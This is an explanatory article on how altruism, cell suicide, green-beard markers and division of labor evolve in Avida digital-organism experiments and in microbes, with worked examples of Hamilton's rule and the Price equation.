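| Kin inclusivity level | Direct: kin sped up | Indirect: non-kin slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 1 | Less than at level 3 | About as high as at levels 0 and 3 |
| 3 (default) | 10.32% | 7.11% |
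| 10 | Less than at level 3 | 4.67% |
| 20 and 30 | Less than at level 3 | Less than at level 3 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The levels in the table come from the dissertation. In the 2019 paper, Vostinar and colleagues list 0, 1, 3, 5, 30 and 100 as the levels they tested but also report a result for level 10, so that list is probably wrong.

With the direct version, a broad definition of kin helps the suicide gene early on and harms it later. At update 500, about 17 generations into the run, the average suicide sped up 7.32 of a possible 24 neighbors at level 0 and 19.67 at level 3. All the organisms were still close copies of one ancestor, but many had one or two mutations, which excluded them from the benefit at level 0.

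Cheaters then became a problem at level 100, the broadest definition of kin. At update 2000, about 67 generations into the run, the average suicide at level 100 sped up 18.31 neighbors that had no suicide instruction, compared with 4.72 at level 3. By then, many organisms without the instruction differed from the altruists at more than three positions, so suicides at level 3 no longer helped them. At level 100, they could never become different enough to be excluded, and suicide ended up no more common than in the controls.

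Hamilton's rule, applied carelessly, would predict a different outcome at level 100. Suppose that each suicide reduces the actor's expected offspring by 1 and that a fivefold speed-up gives each of 24 neighbors 4 extra offspring. The benefit b is then 96, so the gene should spread if relatedness is above 1/96, or about 0.01. Relatedness was probably well above that. If all the surrounding cells were full, about a quarter of the neighbors carried the gene, which is far more than average if the gene was rare in the population.

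A suicide's final effect on reproduction depends on local competition as well as the immediate speed-up. At level 100, a suicide speeds up altruists and cheaters alike, and these neighbors compete mainly with one another for a few cells. A surviving altruist that runs five times as fast gains nothing on a neighboring cheater that also runs five times as fast. Kay and colleagues warned of this kind of cancellation, and it may explain much of the failure. At level 3, most of the cheaters get no speed-up, so the altruists gain on their closest competitors.

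### Harming rivals instead of helping kin

The indirect version works only if non-kin are nearby to slow down. At update 500, the average suicide slowed 14.23 neighbors at level 0 but only 0.27 at level 3, because nearly every neighbor was still within three mutations of the actor. At level 100 there were no non-kin to slow, so the instruction killed the organism for no benefit, as in the controls, and organisms used it at the same rate in both.

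The strictest definition of kin also keeps out cheaters. An organism that has lost the suicide instruction differs from its parent by at least one mutation, so at level 0 it immediately becomes a target. Vostinar and colleagues found that cheaters never invaded at this level. But the same rule makes every other mutant a target, including those with useful mutations. Little variation survives, so there are few targets and further suicides bring less benefit.

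Early on, the indirect version harmed about 50 times as many neighbors at level 0 as at level 3, yet by the end organisms used it about equally often at both levels. Vostinar and colleagues do not explain this in detail. A likely reason is that the populations had hardly begun to diverge when the early counts were taken. As mutations accumulated, a suicide at level 3 would have harmed more non-kin, while at level 0 the penalty on mutants kept the population uniform. The counts of affected neighbors and cheaters all come from the first few thousand updates of the run, whereas the percentages in the table come from its end.

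The direct version produced more suicide than the indirect one at the default level, but Vostinar and colleagues report that some populations with the direct version never evolved suicide under conditions where the indirect version always produced some. They conclude that direct help works over a narrower range of kin inclusivity levels. They also suggest that natural selection could favor direct help, such as a bacterium's removal of a deadly virus, over the release of toxins.

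That suggestion is weaker than the experimental result. Making a relative five times faster gives it an advantage over every organism it meets, including rivals that were far from the suicide, while making a rival five times slower helps the actor's kin only against that rival and its descendants. In nature, the size of the effect will also vary between mechanisms, and a toxin that kills is more powerful than one that slows its victims.

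### What the experimenters supplied

The set-up made it easier for suicide to evolve, partly by including a suicide instruction and partly by giving suicide a very large effect on neighbors. Vostinar and colleagues compared this large effect only with no effect, so their experiments do not show how small the benefit can be before suicide stops spreading, or whether a twofold change in metabolic rate would be enough.

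Recognition of kin was also perfect at every level. Vostinar and colleagues conclude that suicide could evolve only with accurate discrimination between kin and non-kin, but they varied how strictly kin was defined. An organism at level 100 applies, without error, a definition that includes everyone. To test accuracy, an experimenter would have to make the comparison of genomes fail some of the time, so that some kin miss out on help and some strangers receive it.

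Finally, few traits besides suicide could give a lineage an advantage, because Vostinar and colleagues had switched off the logic problems. Organisms could still evolve to copy themselves in fewer instructions. In the standard environment, a lineage that evolves the ability to solve a valuable problem might spread quickly whether or not it carries the suicide gene.

### Other explanations for cell suicide

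Vostinar and colleagues designed the experiments to address a dispute about why single-celled organisms kill themselves. In an animal, a cell that destroys itself can benefit the rest of the body, whose cells are its close relatives, but when a single-celled organism destroys itself, none of the organism remains to benefit. The traditional explanation is that its relatives benefit, but biologists have proposed several alternatives in which the death need not benefit any organism.

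One explanation is that suicide is left over from an earlier environment, where the same mechanism was useful. Another is that the gene for suicide spreads because it is linked to something beneficial. It may spread by hitchhiking, which means it sits in the same genome as a highly advantageous mutation, or it may have a second effect that more than makes up for the deaths. Death could also be a malfunction of the cell's machinery that selection has not shaped.

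These explanations are hard to test in living cells. Nobody knows the past environments of most ancient organisms in detail, and to rule out a malfunction, an experimenter would have to switch the benefit to relatives on and off while keeping everything else the same. In Avida, an experimenter can do this by changing one number. In the experiments, the environment never changed, organisms could not break down with age, and there were no logic problems to solve, so the suicide gene could not spread alongside genes that earned rewards for solving them. It could still have spread alongside a mutation for faster copying, but that could also have happened in the controls, where suicide stayed rare.

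This supports the claim that benefits to relatives are sufficient for suicide to evolve. Vostinar and colleagues do not claim that these benefits are necessary, and they state that other factors may also produce suicide. Their experiments removed those factors and so could not measure their strength. They suggest that the same system could be used to test them. One such test would presumably turn the logic problems back on and measure how often suicide spreads by hitchhiking when it helps no other organism.

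Different explanations can also apply to the same organism at different times. In her dissertation, Vostinar argues that researchers have often confused how a cooperative trait originates with how it is maintained, and that the two may depend on different pressures. A mechanism for cell death could begin as a malfunction or a side effect and persist later because it helps relatives. The Avida experiments cover both stages, since suicide was absent at the start and still common after 2,000 generations. But suicide could originate unusually easily in Avida, because a single mutation could supply a complete suicide instruction, including its effect on neighbors and its test for kinship. A bacterium would have to evolve the toxin, a way to release it, and resistance in its relatives.

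## How help reaches carriers of the same genes

Suicide did not spread in Avida when Vostinar and colleagues counted every neighbor as kin, even though many neighbors on a grid are relatives. In 1992, the biologist Peter Taylor showed that living among relatives does not favor altruism in a simple viscous population, meaning one in which offspring settle close to home. Hamilton had earlier thought altruism likely to emerge in viscous populations because genetic similarity follows location, according to Discover Magazine's *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, a discussion of his paper of that name.

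### Relatives that compete for the same places

In Taylor's model, the world consists of many patches, each with room for the same number of adults. Each adult produces many juveniles and then dies. Some juveniles move to other patches and the rest stay. The juveniles on each patch then compete for its places on equal terms.

Suppose that each patch holds 10 adults, that they reproduce by copying themselves, and that 10 percent of juveniles move away. The chance that two adults on a patch both started life there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they did, there is a 1 in 10 chance that they have the same parent. Otherwise their parents were two different adults from that patch, with the usual relatedness between neighbors. The relatedness r between neighbors therefore settles at the value that satisfies

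r = 0.81 × (0.1 + 0.9r)

which is about 0.30.

Suppose one adult gives up 1 of its many juveniles, which lets the other nine adults produce 10 more between them. The left side of Hamilton's rule, rb, is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, three times the altruist's loss. But the patch now has 9 more juveniles and the same number of places. About 8.1 of the 9 stay, taking places that other juveniles would have won. About 7.3 of the displaced juveniles (90%) come from the same patch. The altruist's average relatedness to these is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37, since some are its own offspring. Displacement therefore subtracts 7.3 × 0.37, or about 2.7. The total is 3.0 − 1 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the gene becomes rarer.

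A larger benefit does not change the total. If the altruist's sacrifice produced 100 more juveniles, the total would be 29.9 − 1 − 29.6, which is again −0.7. In general, the total is −c(1 − r), which does not depend on b.

This is the extreme case of the cancellation that Kay and colleagues describe, and it depends on the model's assumptions that every patch is full, all adults die at the same time, and help goes to patch-mates whatever genes they carry. Competition among relatives also matters outside this model. Van Dyken (2010) writes in *The Components of Kin Competition* that such competition is well known to change the rate, and often the direction, of evolution in subdivided populations.

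Exploding organisms avoid part of the problem because an explosion removes competitors, whereas the help in Taylor's model adds them. Another way to avoid the problem is to direct help at carriers of the gene more precisely than location does.

### Kin, similar genomes and green beards

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) ran competitions in Avida between several methods of directing help. They expected selection to favor the most accurate method available, defining accuracy as the probability that the recipient carries a copy of the altruist's gene.

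Organisms in these experiments could donate metabolic units, a milder form of altruism than suicide. These units let an organism run its program faster. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and each organism could donate at most 100 times. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs in a world of 3,600 cells. Unusually for Avida, the organisms reproduced sexually. Each offspring combined parts of two genomes, and mates came from anywhere in the population.

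In the first experiment, mutation could supply three new instructions. One donated to a neighboring parent or offspring, another donated to a random neighbor, and a neutral one did nothing. Organisms evolved to donate to kin nearly 100 times each. In runs without the kin instruction, organisms used random donation less often than the neutral instruction, so selection worked against indiscriminate help. Taylor's cancellation may explain this, but mating with distant partners also lowers relatedness between neighbors, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

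Clune and colleagues then added an instruction that donated to any neighbor with a similar genome, meaning one fewer than 15 changes away from the donor's. This was more accurate than helping kin, because about 35 percent of donations to kin had gone to organisms more than 15 changes away. Sexual reproduction can make a parent and its offspring quite different. When both options were available, each organism donated about 90 times based on similarity and fewer than 10 times based on kinship.

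The researchers had chosen the limit of 15 to make similarity the more accurate guide, so the result supports the claim that selection favors accuracy but does not show that similarity is always a better guide than kinship. At lower mutation rates, organisms were more alike and similarity did less well. Pennock, one of the researchers, said in MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* that populations altruistic toward kin would evolve to help similar organisms instead. In these runs, however, both instructions were available from the start, so neither had to replace one that was already established.

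The most accurate method would detect the altruism gene itself. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and also makes them help anyone who has the marker. Richard Dawkins later named this a green beard. In the Avida version, organisms donated only to neighbors that had the green-beard instruction and used it at least once. Avida checked for use by running each newborn in a separate test environment to see whether it donated. Targeting by genetic similarity easily outperformed this method, which Clune and colleagues had at first expected to do best.

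### Why the marker had to change with the level of altruism

An organism needed to make only one green-beard donation to qualify for help. If every organism makes two donations and receives two, each gives up 10 units and gains 100. A mutant that makes only one gives up 5 and still gains 100, so selection favors such mutants until every organism makes only one donation. Biologists call an organism that has the marker but does not give the expected help a falsebeard, so this mutant is a partial falsebeard.

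Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations. In each case, the number of donations rose to the required level and barely exceeded it. When the requirement was 100, the maximum allowed, the green beard beat both kinship and similarity.

Help directed by kinship or similarity did not need a requirement, because close relatives tend to be about equally generous. In a thought experiment by Clune and colleagues, a mutant that gives less receives help only from its closest relatives, and it replaces them. Its descendants can then get help only from one another, and more generous, distantly related groups outcompete them. A mutant that gives more does badly at first, because it helps relatives that give less. If those relatives happen to die out, its descendants can soon become different enough from the old population to help only one another. Altruism can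 therefore increase, though each increase needs some luck to begin.

The researchers then designed a rule, called identical beard color, that used a marker that changed with the amount of help. An organism donated only to organisms that had the same instruction and made the same number of donations. A mutant that gave less immediately lost the old group's help and could exchange help only with others like itself. This rule outperformed those based on kinship and similarity, and donations stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations.

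The table shows the average number of copies of each instruction per genome at the end of the runs. An instruction with many more copies than the neutral one has probably been under positive selection.

| Methods available | Kin | Similarity | Marker | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin only | 7.95 | – | – | 2.72 |
| Kin and similarity | 3.16 | 5.1 | – | 2.80 |
| Both, plus green beard requiring 1 donation | 3.11 | 4.90 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
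| Both, plus green beard requiring 100 donations | 1.47 | 1.46 | 5.61 | 2.94 |
| Both, plus identical beard color | 1.46 | 1.50 | 3.61 | 3.01 |

In the last row, the difference between the marker and the neutral instruction is not statistically significant. The evidence for the marker there is that organisms executed the beard-color instruction nearly 100 times each.

In the beard-color runs, donors and recipients differed by an average of about 53 changes in genomes of 100 instructions, compared with about 14 for donations to kin. Most of the help therefore went to organisms that the other methods would not have identified. The method also won when offspring landed at random in the population, so it did not depend on relatives living close together. It worked because donors and recipients shared the gene and used it at the same level.

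Clune and colleagues doubt that living things use this method. A single gene would have to produce the marker, the recognition and the help, and each mutation that changed the amount of help would have to change the marker to match. They point out that known green beards mostly involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to kill another organism, so an organism cannot give slightly less help. In Avida, a set of separate markers, each with its own fixed amount of help, worked about as well as identical beard color.

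### Mutation and the limits of kinship

The suicide experiments also relied on similarity, but with a much narrower default limit of three differences. How well a limit works depends on how fast genomes diverge. Johnson, Goldsby and colleagues (2014) found in *The evolution of kin inclusivity levels* that large populations and high mutation rates favor suicide.

A rough calculation suggests that the best limit should also be wider when the mutation rate is higher. At 0.02 mutations per copied genome, two lineages that split from one parent need about 100 generations to become four instructions apart. A cheater that has lost the suicide instruction already differs at one position, so under a limit of three it would still count as kin for about 75 generations. At 0.75 mutations per genome, the rate in Clune and colleagues' experiments, copying errors alone would produce four differences in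 under three generations. The same limit would then exclude cheaters almost at once, but it would also exclude many altruists that are close relatives.

Population size probably has a similar effect. Two organisms in a large population tend to have a more distant common ancestor, so they differ at more positions. More organisms then fall outside any given limit, and an explosion is more likely to have targets.

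### Counting relatives before exploding

Even with a good definition of kin, an organism can explode when no competitors are nearby. In *More Bang For Your Buck*, Johnson and colleagues gave organisms a way to avoid this, based on quorum sensing in bacteria. Many bacteria release a signaling protein and respond to its local concentration, which depends on how many of their own kind are nearby.

The Avida version used two instructions. The first calculates the proportion of the 24 surrounding cells that contain relatives, with the same limit of three differences. If the proportion is below a threshold set by the organism's own program, the instruction stores TRUE in one of the organism's registers. The second gives the organism a 5 percent chance of exploding, but only if the register holds TRUE. Organisms had to evolve the right combination, and checking took processing time that they could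 have spent on copying themselves.

Johnson and colleagues evolved populations on a 60 by 60 grid for 30,000 updates, or about 3,000 generations. The ancestor could only copy itself. By the end, organisms typically executed the sensing instruction about once and the exploding instruction twice, compared with 0.04 times for a neutral instruction. In a separate treatment, organisms could acquire only the plain explode instruction, which ignores neighbors.

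The evolved threshold was about 92 percent relatives. Johnson and colleagues interpret this to mean that an organism would risk exploding if it had at least one unrelated neighbor or empty cell. But with 24 neighbors, one such cell leaves 95.8 percent relatives, above the threshold, and two leave 91.7 percent, just below it. The typical organism therefore probably needed two such cells before it would risk exploding.

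Organisms that sensed their neighbors killed an average of 2.00 competitors per explosion, against 1.23 for those that did not. They also exploded less often, typically 0.35 times per organism against 0.75. These rates probably cover more than one generation, because an organism that executes the instruction twice has at most a 10 percent chance of exploding. Multiplying kills per explosion by explosions per organism gives about 0.70 kills per organism with sensing and 0.92 without it. The sensing populations therefore killed somewhat fewer competitors in total, but lost less than half as many of their own members.

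To test whether this saving was worth the processing time, Johnson and colleagues made the two strategies compete. They wrote an ancestor for each strategy by hand and prevented mutation from adding or removing the instructions involved, so neither side could produce cheaters by losing them. They ran each contest 30 times.

| Starting share with quorum sensing | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Quorum sensing won all 30 runs |
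| 5% | Quorum sensing died out in all 30 runs |
| 95% | Quorum sensing won all 30 runs |

In each unequal contest, the strategy that started with a 95 percent majority won. Quorum sensing's win from that position is therefore weak evidence for its benefits, since plain exploders did just as well from the same start. Only the equal contest shows an advantage for sensing.

The failed invasion shows that a better strategy can still fail to replace its rival. Johnson and colleagues do not explain the failure, but a likely reason is the same one that keeps a new suicide gene from spreading in a well-mixed world. When a member of a small minority explodes, most of the organisms close enough to fill the emptied cells belong to the majority. If the two lineages counted as non-kin to each other, as is likely, the majority's explosions also killed members of the minority. Better timing was not enough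 to overcome being outnumbered 19 to 1. Quorum sensing starts to win at some share between 5 and 50 percent, but Johnson and colleagues did not test values in between.

A new mutant starts at a frequency of 1 in 3,600, far below even 5 percent. Quorum sensing would therefore have great difficulty spreading through a population that already used plain explosions. In the runs where it did evolve, the plain explosion instruction was unavailable, so it had no established rival to displace. The researchers also deliberately kept the burden of sensing low, and they suggest testing what happens when it is higher.

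Sensing also does not remove the need for population structure. In her dissertation, Vostinar used a system other than Avida to simulate bacteria that share a useful product. When no organism cooperated at the start, cooperation evolved only in spatially structured populations. Selection worked against cooperation in well-mixed populations that started with it.

### Whether marker-based altruism lasts

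The markers in Clune and colleagues' experiments were hard to fake because Avida checked them. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags*, studied markers that anyone can fake. In their simulation, each individual has one of four tags. Two other genes determine whether it helps neighbors with the same tag and whether it helps neighbors with a different one. The tag and these two genes mutate separately, so a selfish individual can easily carry the tag of a helpful group.

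The simulated world had 2,500 sites and 2,000 individuals. Giving help lowered an individual's chance of reproducing by 0.01, and receiving it raised that chance by 0.03. After 2,000 periods, 77 percent of individuals helped only those with their own tag, and 91.0 percent of all choices were cooperative. When all tags looked alike, cooperation fell to 15.6 percent, so even an unreliable marker led to much more cooperation than none.

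Selfish individuals appeared within helpful groups and did well there at first. But individuals in a selfish region got no help from each other, so neighboring regions of helpers with a different tag expanded into it. Selfish individuals had only a local effect as long as several tags remained in the population.

This process depends on local reproduction. When offspring landed at random, or individuals interacted at random, less than 1 percent of interactions were cooperative. With more crowding (10 percent of sites empty instead of 20 percent), offspring ended up farther from their parents, and cooperation fell to 60 percent.

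Axelrod and colleagues also measured relatedness among neighbors with the same tag. It was 0.63 after 25 generations and 0.33 after 2,000, close to the point where Hamilton's rule breaks even (0.01/0.03). They attribute the fall to the growth of the groups. In a large group, offspring tend to settle farther from their parents, so neighbors are less closely related. The spread of altruism reduced the relatedness that supported it, which kept altruism from taking over completely.

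A model by Jansen and van Baalen, which Clune and colleagues discuss, gave a less stable outcome. Beard color and altruism were again separate traits. Cheaters eventually replaced each group of altruists while new groups formed elsewhere, so altruism lasted in the population as a whole but not in any one group. Jansen and van Baalen concluded that altruism becomes less stable as its link to beard color tightens, whereas Clune and colleagues found high and lasting altruism when the link was perfect. Clune and colleagues argue that the earlier model describes ordinary kin selection, in which altruism persists because altruists form new groups faster than cheaters can replace them.

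A more complicated marker may be harder to exploit. Bavik (2024), in *Models of Altruism by Phenotypic Similarity*, modeled altruists that compare many traits and help only those similar enough to themselves. These altruists evaded cheaters even under strong selection. They also benefited from adjusting their standard to the partners they met, even when they measured traits imperfectly.

Some microbes have such markers. According to ASM's *Kin or Nonkin?*, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* recognize each other only if they have identical or very similar versions of a surface protein, TraA, which varies widely between strains.

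In the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, starving cells gather into a structure in which about 80 percent become spores and the rest die to form a stalk. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, altered one of two genes by which the cells recognize one another. Cells with a permanently active version of the gene tended to join the stalk, and their normal partners made 24 percent more spores than they did alone. Cells without the gene made very few spores alone but more than seven times as many in a mixture, while their partners made 24 percent fewer. These cheaters could exploit only partners with a matching version of the second gene, so, as with tags, they mainly harmed their own type.

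The evidence for altruism is less complete than the evidence for cheating. Altruism requires a cost to the actor, and Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues found no significant change in the number of spores the active cells made.

Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, examined a case closer to identical beard color. The gene *gsf2* produces a sticky surface protein that makes cells clump together in acid. Yeast with the gene switched on grew more slowly in normal conditions than yeast without it, but survived better in strong acid. The protein acts as both marker and help, because sticking together protects the cells.

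Wu and Han tested whether cells without the gene could exploit the clumps. In equal mixtures, carriers made up more than 80 percent of the clumps after 36 hours and less than 20 percent of the free-floating cells. Some cells without the gene still got into the clumps and reduced the carriers' growth. When these cells began at about 1 percent of the population, they stayed near that level in normal conditions and became rarer in acid. Carriers could therefore keep these cells from spreading, at least over the few days of the experiment.

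The cheaters in these mixtures had lost the gene. In Avida, green beards failed because of a different kind of cheater, which kept the marker but gave less help. Natural variation in *gsf2* makes this kind possible in yeast. The protein contains a repeated segment that appears between 5 and 35 times in different strains, and Wu and Han think these differences probably affect how strongly the cells clump. If cells with more repeats stick mainly to one another, marker and help change together, as in the beard-color experiment. If they stick equally well to cells with few repeats, those cells could gain protection while giving up less.

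The gene originated very recently, and 8 of the 36 strains that Wu and Han examined had versions that were probably broken, so its history does not show that it lasts. Loss of the gene would be unsurprising in places where acid is rare, since it harms carriers there and gives them little protection.

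## Division of labor when groups compete

The members of an insect colony depend on one another even more than clumped yeast cells do, and some of them do work that lowers their own reproduction. Whether selection favors such work depends on the balance between competition inside groups and competition between them. In the early 1970s, the geneticist George Price published an equation that quantifies both.

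### The Price equation

For a population that consists of groups of equal size, the equation is

W̄ ΔP = Cov(W, p) + E(W Δp)

Here p is the altruists' share of one group and P is their share of the whole population. W is the average number of offspring per member of a group, W̄ is the same average for the whole population, and Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance Cov(W, p) measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more altruists grow faster. E(W Δp) measures selection within groups. It is the average change in the altruists' share inside a group, weighted by W.

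Suppose one group of 100 organisms has 80 altruists and another group of 100 has 20. Each organism leaves 1 offspring plus 5 times the altruists' share of its group, except that altruists leave 1 fewer.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 5 | 2 | |
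| Altruists among the offspring | 320 of 420 (76.2%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) | 340 of 600 (56.7%) |

Altruists become rarer in both groups but more common overall, because the group with more of them grows more. Group 1 leaves 4.2 offspring per member and group 2 leaves 1.8, respectively 1.2 above and 1.2 below the average of 3. The share of altruists is 0.3 above average in group 1 and 0.3 below in group 2, so the covariance between the two is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Adding the within-group term of −0.16 gives 0.20, and dividing by W̄ = 3 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points, as in the table.

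This happens only if the groups differ enough. If they start with 70 and 30 altruists instead, the altruists' overall share falls from 50 to 48.3 percent.

The gain is also temporary unless new groups form. The share of altruists falls within each group every generation, so if the same two groups kept growing, altruists would eventually disappear from both. If the offspring mixed completely before forming new groups, every group would have the same share of altruists, the covariance would be zero, and only the loss within groups would remain. Altruism lasts if groups with different shares of altruists keep forming.

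### The dispute over kin and group selection

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for this example. Each altruist gives its group 5 offspring in total at a cost of 1. On average, 68 percent of the members of an altruist's group are altruists, counting the altruist itself. The population average is 50 percent, so relatedness is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. Altruism spreads because rb − c = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8, which is positive. Multiplying 0.8 by the variance of the trait in the population, 0.25, gives 0.20, the same result as the Price equation.

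Biologists differ on how much this agreement matters. In 2010, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that relatedness was not a key factor in the evolution of eusocial insects, whose nonreproducing workers raise the offspring of one or a few queens. They considered ordinary natural selection theory, applied to precise models of population structure, a simpler and better approach.

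The New York Times (2010) reported why Wilson had lost confidence in the older theory. In ants, bees and wasps, a female is more closely related to her sisters (3/4) than to her own offspring (1/2), which seemed to explain why many of these species have sterile workers. But sterile females also evolved in many species without this unusual genetics, and many species that have it never evolved them.

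Those exceptions count against one explanation of sterile workers more than against Hamilton's rule. A female is related to her brothers by only 1/4, so if she raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters, the average is 1/2, the same as for her own offspring. The rule also contains b and c, so high relatedness will not produce sterile workers in a species where helping achieves little.

The critics' mathematical objection is harder to answer. In the example, each altruist adds 5 offspring regardless of how many other altruists there are. If a group instead benefits only when at least half its members are altruists, adding one more matters only when it brings the group to that threshold, so b has no fixed value. Defenders of the rule reply that b and c can be averages over the current population, and that the rule then holds in general. The critics answer that such averages describe the outcome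 but do not predict it.

The argument was still going on five years later, when the blog Why Evolution Is True published *The kin selection argument continues, with those denying its importance holding firm* (2015). The post sides with kin selection and objects mainly to the dismissal of relatedness. The survey by Kay and colleagues supports that objection, since relatives interacted in every model they examined. It does not show that Hamilton's rule is the easiest way to work out what a given model will do, and the critics have a reasonable case on that question of method.

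Digital experiments can show how much selection between groups is needed to overcome selection within them, but they cannot decide between the two theories, because the computer runs the population without using either.

### Groups rewarded for variety

Breeders can select whole groups of living animals. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade raised groups of flour beetles and repeatedly chose either the largest or the smallest to found new groups. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small numbers averaged 20. Cannibalism, which feeds an individual but shrinks its group, was less common when Wade selected for large groups.

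In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) cite this experiment and set up a similar conflict in Avida. Their world had 400 groups of up to 25 organisms. Each organism could be rewarded for only one of five logic tasks. The two simplest tasks doubled its metabolic rate, the next two tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it. Newborns replaced members of their own group, so competition within a group favored the task with the highest reward.

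Every 100 updates, Avida held 400 tournaments, each among five groups drawn at random. The group that performed the most kinds of task won, and Avida copied all its members into the next generation of groups. A group that outperformed all others would win every tournament it entered and leave about five copies per round, while a group that won none would disappear with all its members. These groups reproduced quickly, whereas biologists in the 1960s had doubted group selection because groups reproduce slowly.

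Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations under each of four conditions. They rewarded every task equally to remove the pressure within groups, and picked tournament winners at random to remove the pressure between groups.

| Pressure | Mean number of kinds of task per group (maximum 5) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

Competition between groups was therefore necessary for variety in this environment, and it was strong enough to overcome the difference in rewards between tasks. The conflict was mild, however, because an organism that did the least-rewarded task still ran twice as fast as one that did nothing. It gave up a larger reward but did not harm itself.

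The researchers then made every task harmful. The two simplest tasks cut an organism's speed to a quarter, the next two to half, and the hardest to three quarters. An organism that did no task now had an advantage within its group, but groups still performed an average of 3.66 kinds of task.

Work that slows an organism to a quarter of its speed puts it at a disadvantage within its group, but when the group wins a tournament, Avida copies that organism along with the other members. The work looks like altruism, but whether it lowers the organism's fitness overall depends on how much it raises the group's chance of winning, which Goldsby and colleagues did not measure.

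### Tournaments, migration and founders

The researchers also kept both pressures in place and varied three conditions that affect the balance between the two levels. The table gives the mean number of kinds of task.

| Condition | Results |
|---|---|
| Updates between tournaments | 50: 4.71; 100: 4.51; 250: 4.18; 500: 3.85 |
| Offspring that move to another group | 0%: 4.51; 5%: 2.99; 10%: 2.46; 20%: 2.05 |
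| Founders drawn at random for a new group | 1: 3.02; 2: 3.65; 3: 4.24; 5: 4.43; 15: 4.57; 25: 4.51 |

Longer gaps between tournaments gave competition within groups more time to act, but making the gap ten times as long lowered performance by less than one task. If a generation took 10 to 30 updates, as in the suicide experiments, 500 updates allowed roughly 17 to 50 generations of competition within a group. The organisms also evolved to time their tasks to the tournaments. Populations performed worse when the researchers moved them to a different schedule from the one they had evolved under.

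Migration did much more damage. At the same rate of reproduction, a group of 25 would produce about 80 to 250 offspring between tournaments, so a 5 percent migration rate would bring in about 4 to 12 newcomers each time. The newcomers made the groups more alike, which shrinks the covariance in the Price equation. They also separated organisms from the relatives and partners their ancestors had evolved with. In Hamilton's terms, migration lowers relatedness within groups.

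Groups that grew from one organism performed the fewest tasks, even though their members were close relatives, which should favor cooperation. Goldsby and colleagues suggest that random sampling sometimes picked inferior members as founders. One inferior founder matters less if there are four others. Groups with one founder may also have had too little time to grow and divide up the tasks before the next tournament.

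### How groups kept several roles

The number of founders also affected whether groups contained one lineage or several. The researchers ran each population without mutations for 1,000 updates to remove recent harmful mutants, then counted the changes needed to turn one member's genome into another's. Groups with three founders averaged 0.04 changes, so their members were practically clones. The average was 15.30 with 25 randomly drawn founders and 27.98 when Avida copied the whole group.

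Apart from one outlier, the 30 runs behind that last average had two kinds of outcome. In 18 runs, members of a group differed by about 4 changes on average, and in 11 they differed by about 33. Mixed groups could persist because copying the whole group kept every lineage, whereas a small random sample would often leave one out. Groups with a single lineage did slightly better, performing 4.60 kinds of task against 4.33 for mixed groups.

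Members of a lineage needed a way to take on different roles despite sharing a genome. Organisms in Avida had instructions for sending messages, sensing their location, and reading a number passed from parent to offspring outside the genome. The researchers disabled each ability in turn in evolved groups. The mean number of task types was 4.50 with all abilities working, 4.47 without messages, 4.00 without location, and 3.20 without the inherited number. Parents therefore influenced their offspring's roles, much as a dividing cell passes its state to its daughter cells.

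In mixed groups, the lineage that did the most highly rewarded task ran fastest and would be expected to replace the others. The group would then no longer perform the other lineages' tasks and would lose its tournaments. Goldsby and colleagues found that the faster lineages did not take over because they spent more processing time on each offspring, which offset their extra speed.

Goldsby and colleagues call this reproductive restraint. Genotypes in the same group reproduced at similar rates, and in every group the organisms with higher metabolic rates also put more resources into each offspring. To check that this balance was not simply a feature of Avida, the researchers filled a population with copies of one evolved group and removed competition between groups for 10,000 updates. More than 85 percent of the organisms evolved toward faster reproduction and lost the balance, so the restraint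 depended on competition between groups.

A lineage that restrained its reproduction had fewer offspring within its group but lasted longer because its group kept winning. A lineage that reproduced as fast as it could would gain members until the next tournament and might then lose all of them.

### Specialists that depend on their group

The tournaments rewarded variety directly, so they do not show why variety would be useful. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) tested a possible reason, which goes back to Adam Smith. Workers lose time when they switch tasks, so a group of specialists gets more done.

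*The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) describes an earlier version of the experiment. Each of nine logic tasks drew on its own limited resource, and an organism that performed a task collected up to 5 percent of what remained of that resource. A group reproduced when it had collected 500 units. Repeating one task brought in less each time, so groups that performed several kinds of task reproduced sooner. These groups could be made up of generalists that each did every task or specialists that each did one.

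The members of each group were clones, because mutations occurred only when Avida used a group's stored genome to found a new group. No member could therefore gain an evolutionary advantage over another, so the within-group term of the Price equation was zero. Unlike the organisms in the tournaments, the specialists in these groups did not have to resist cheaters.

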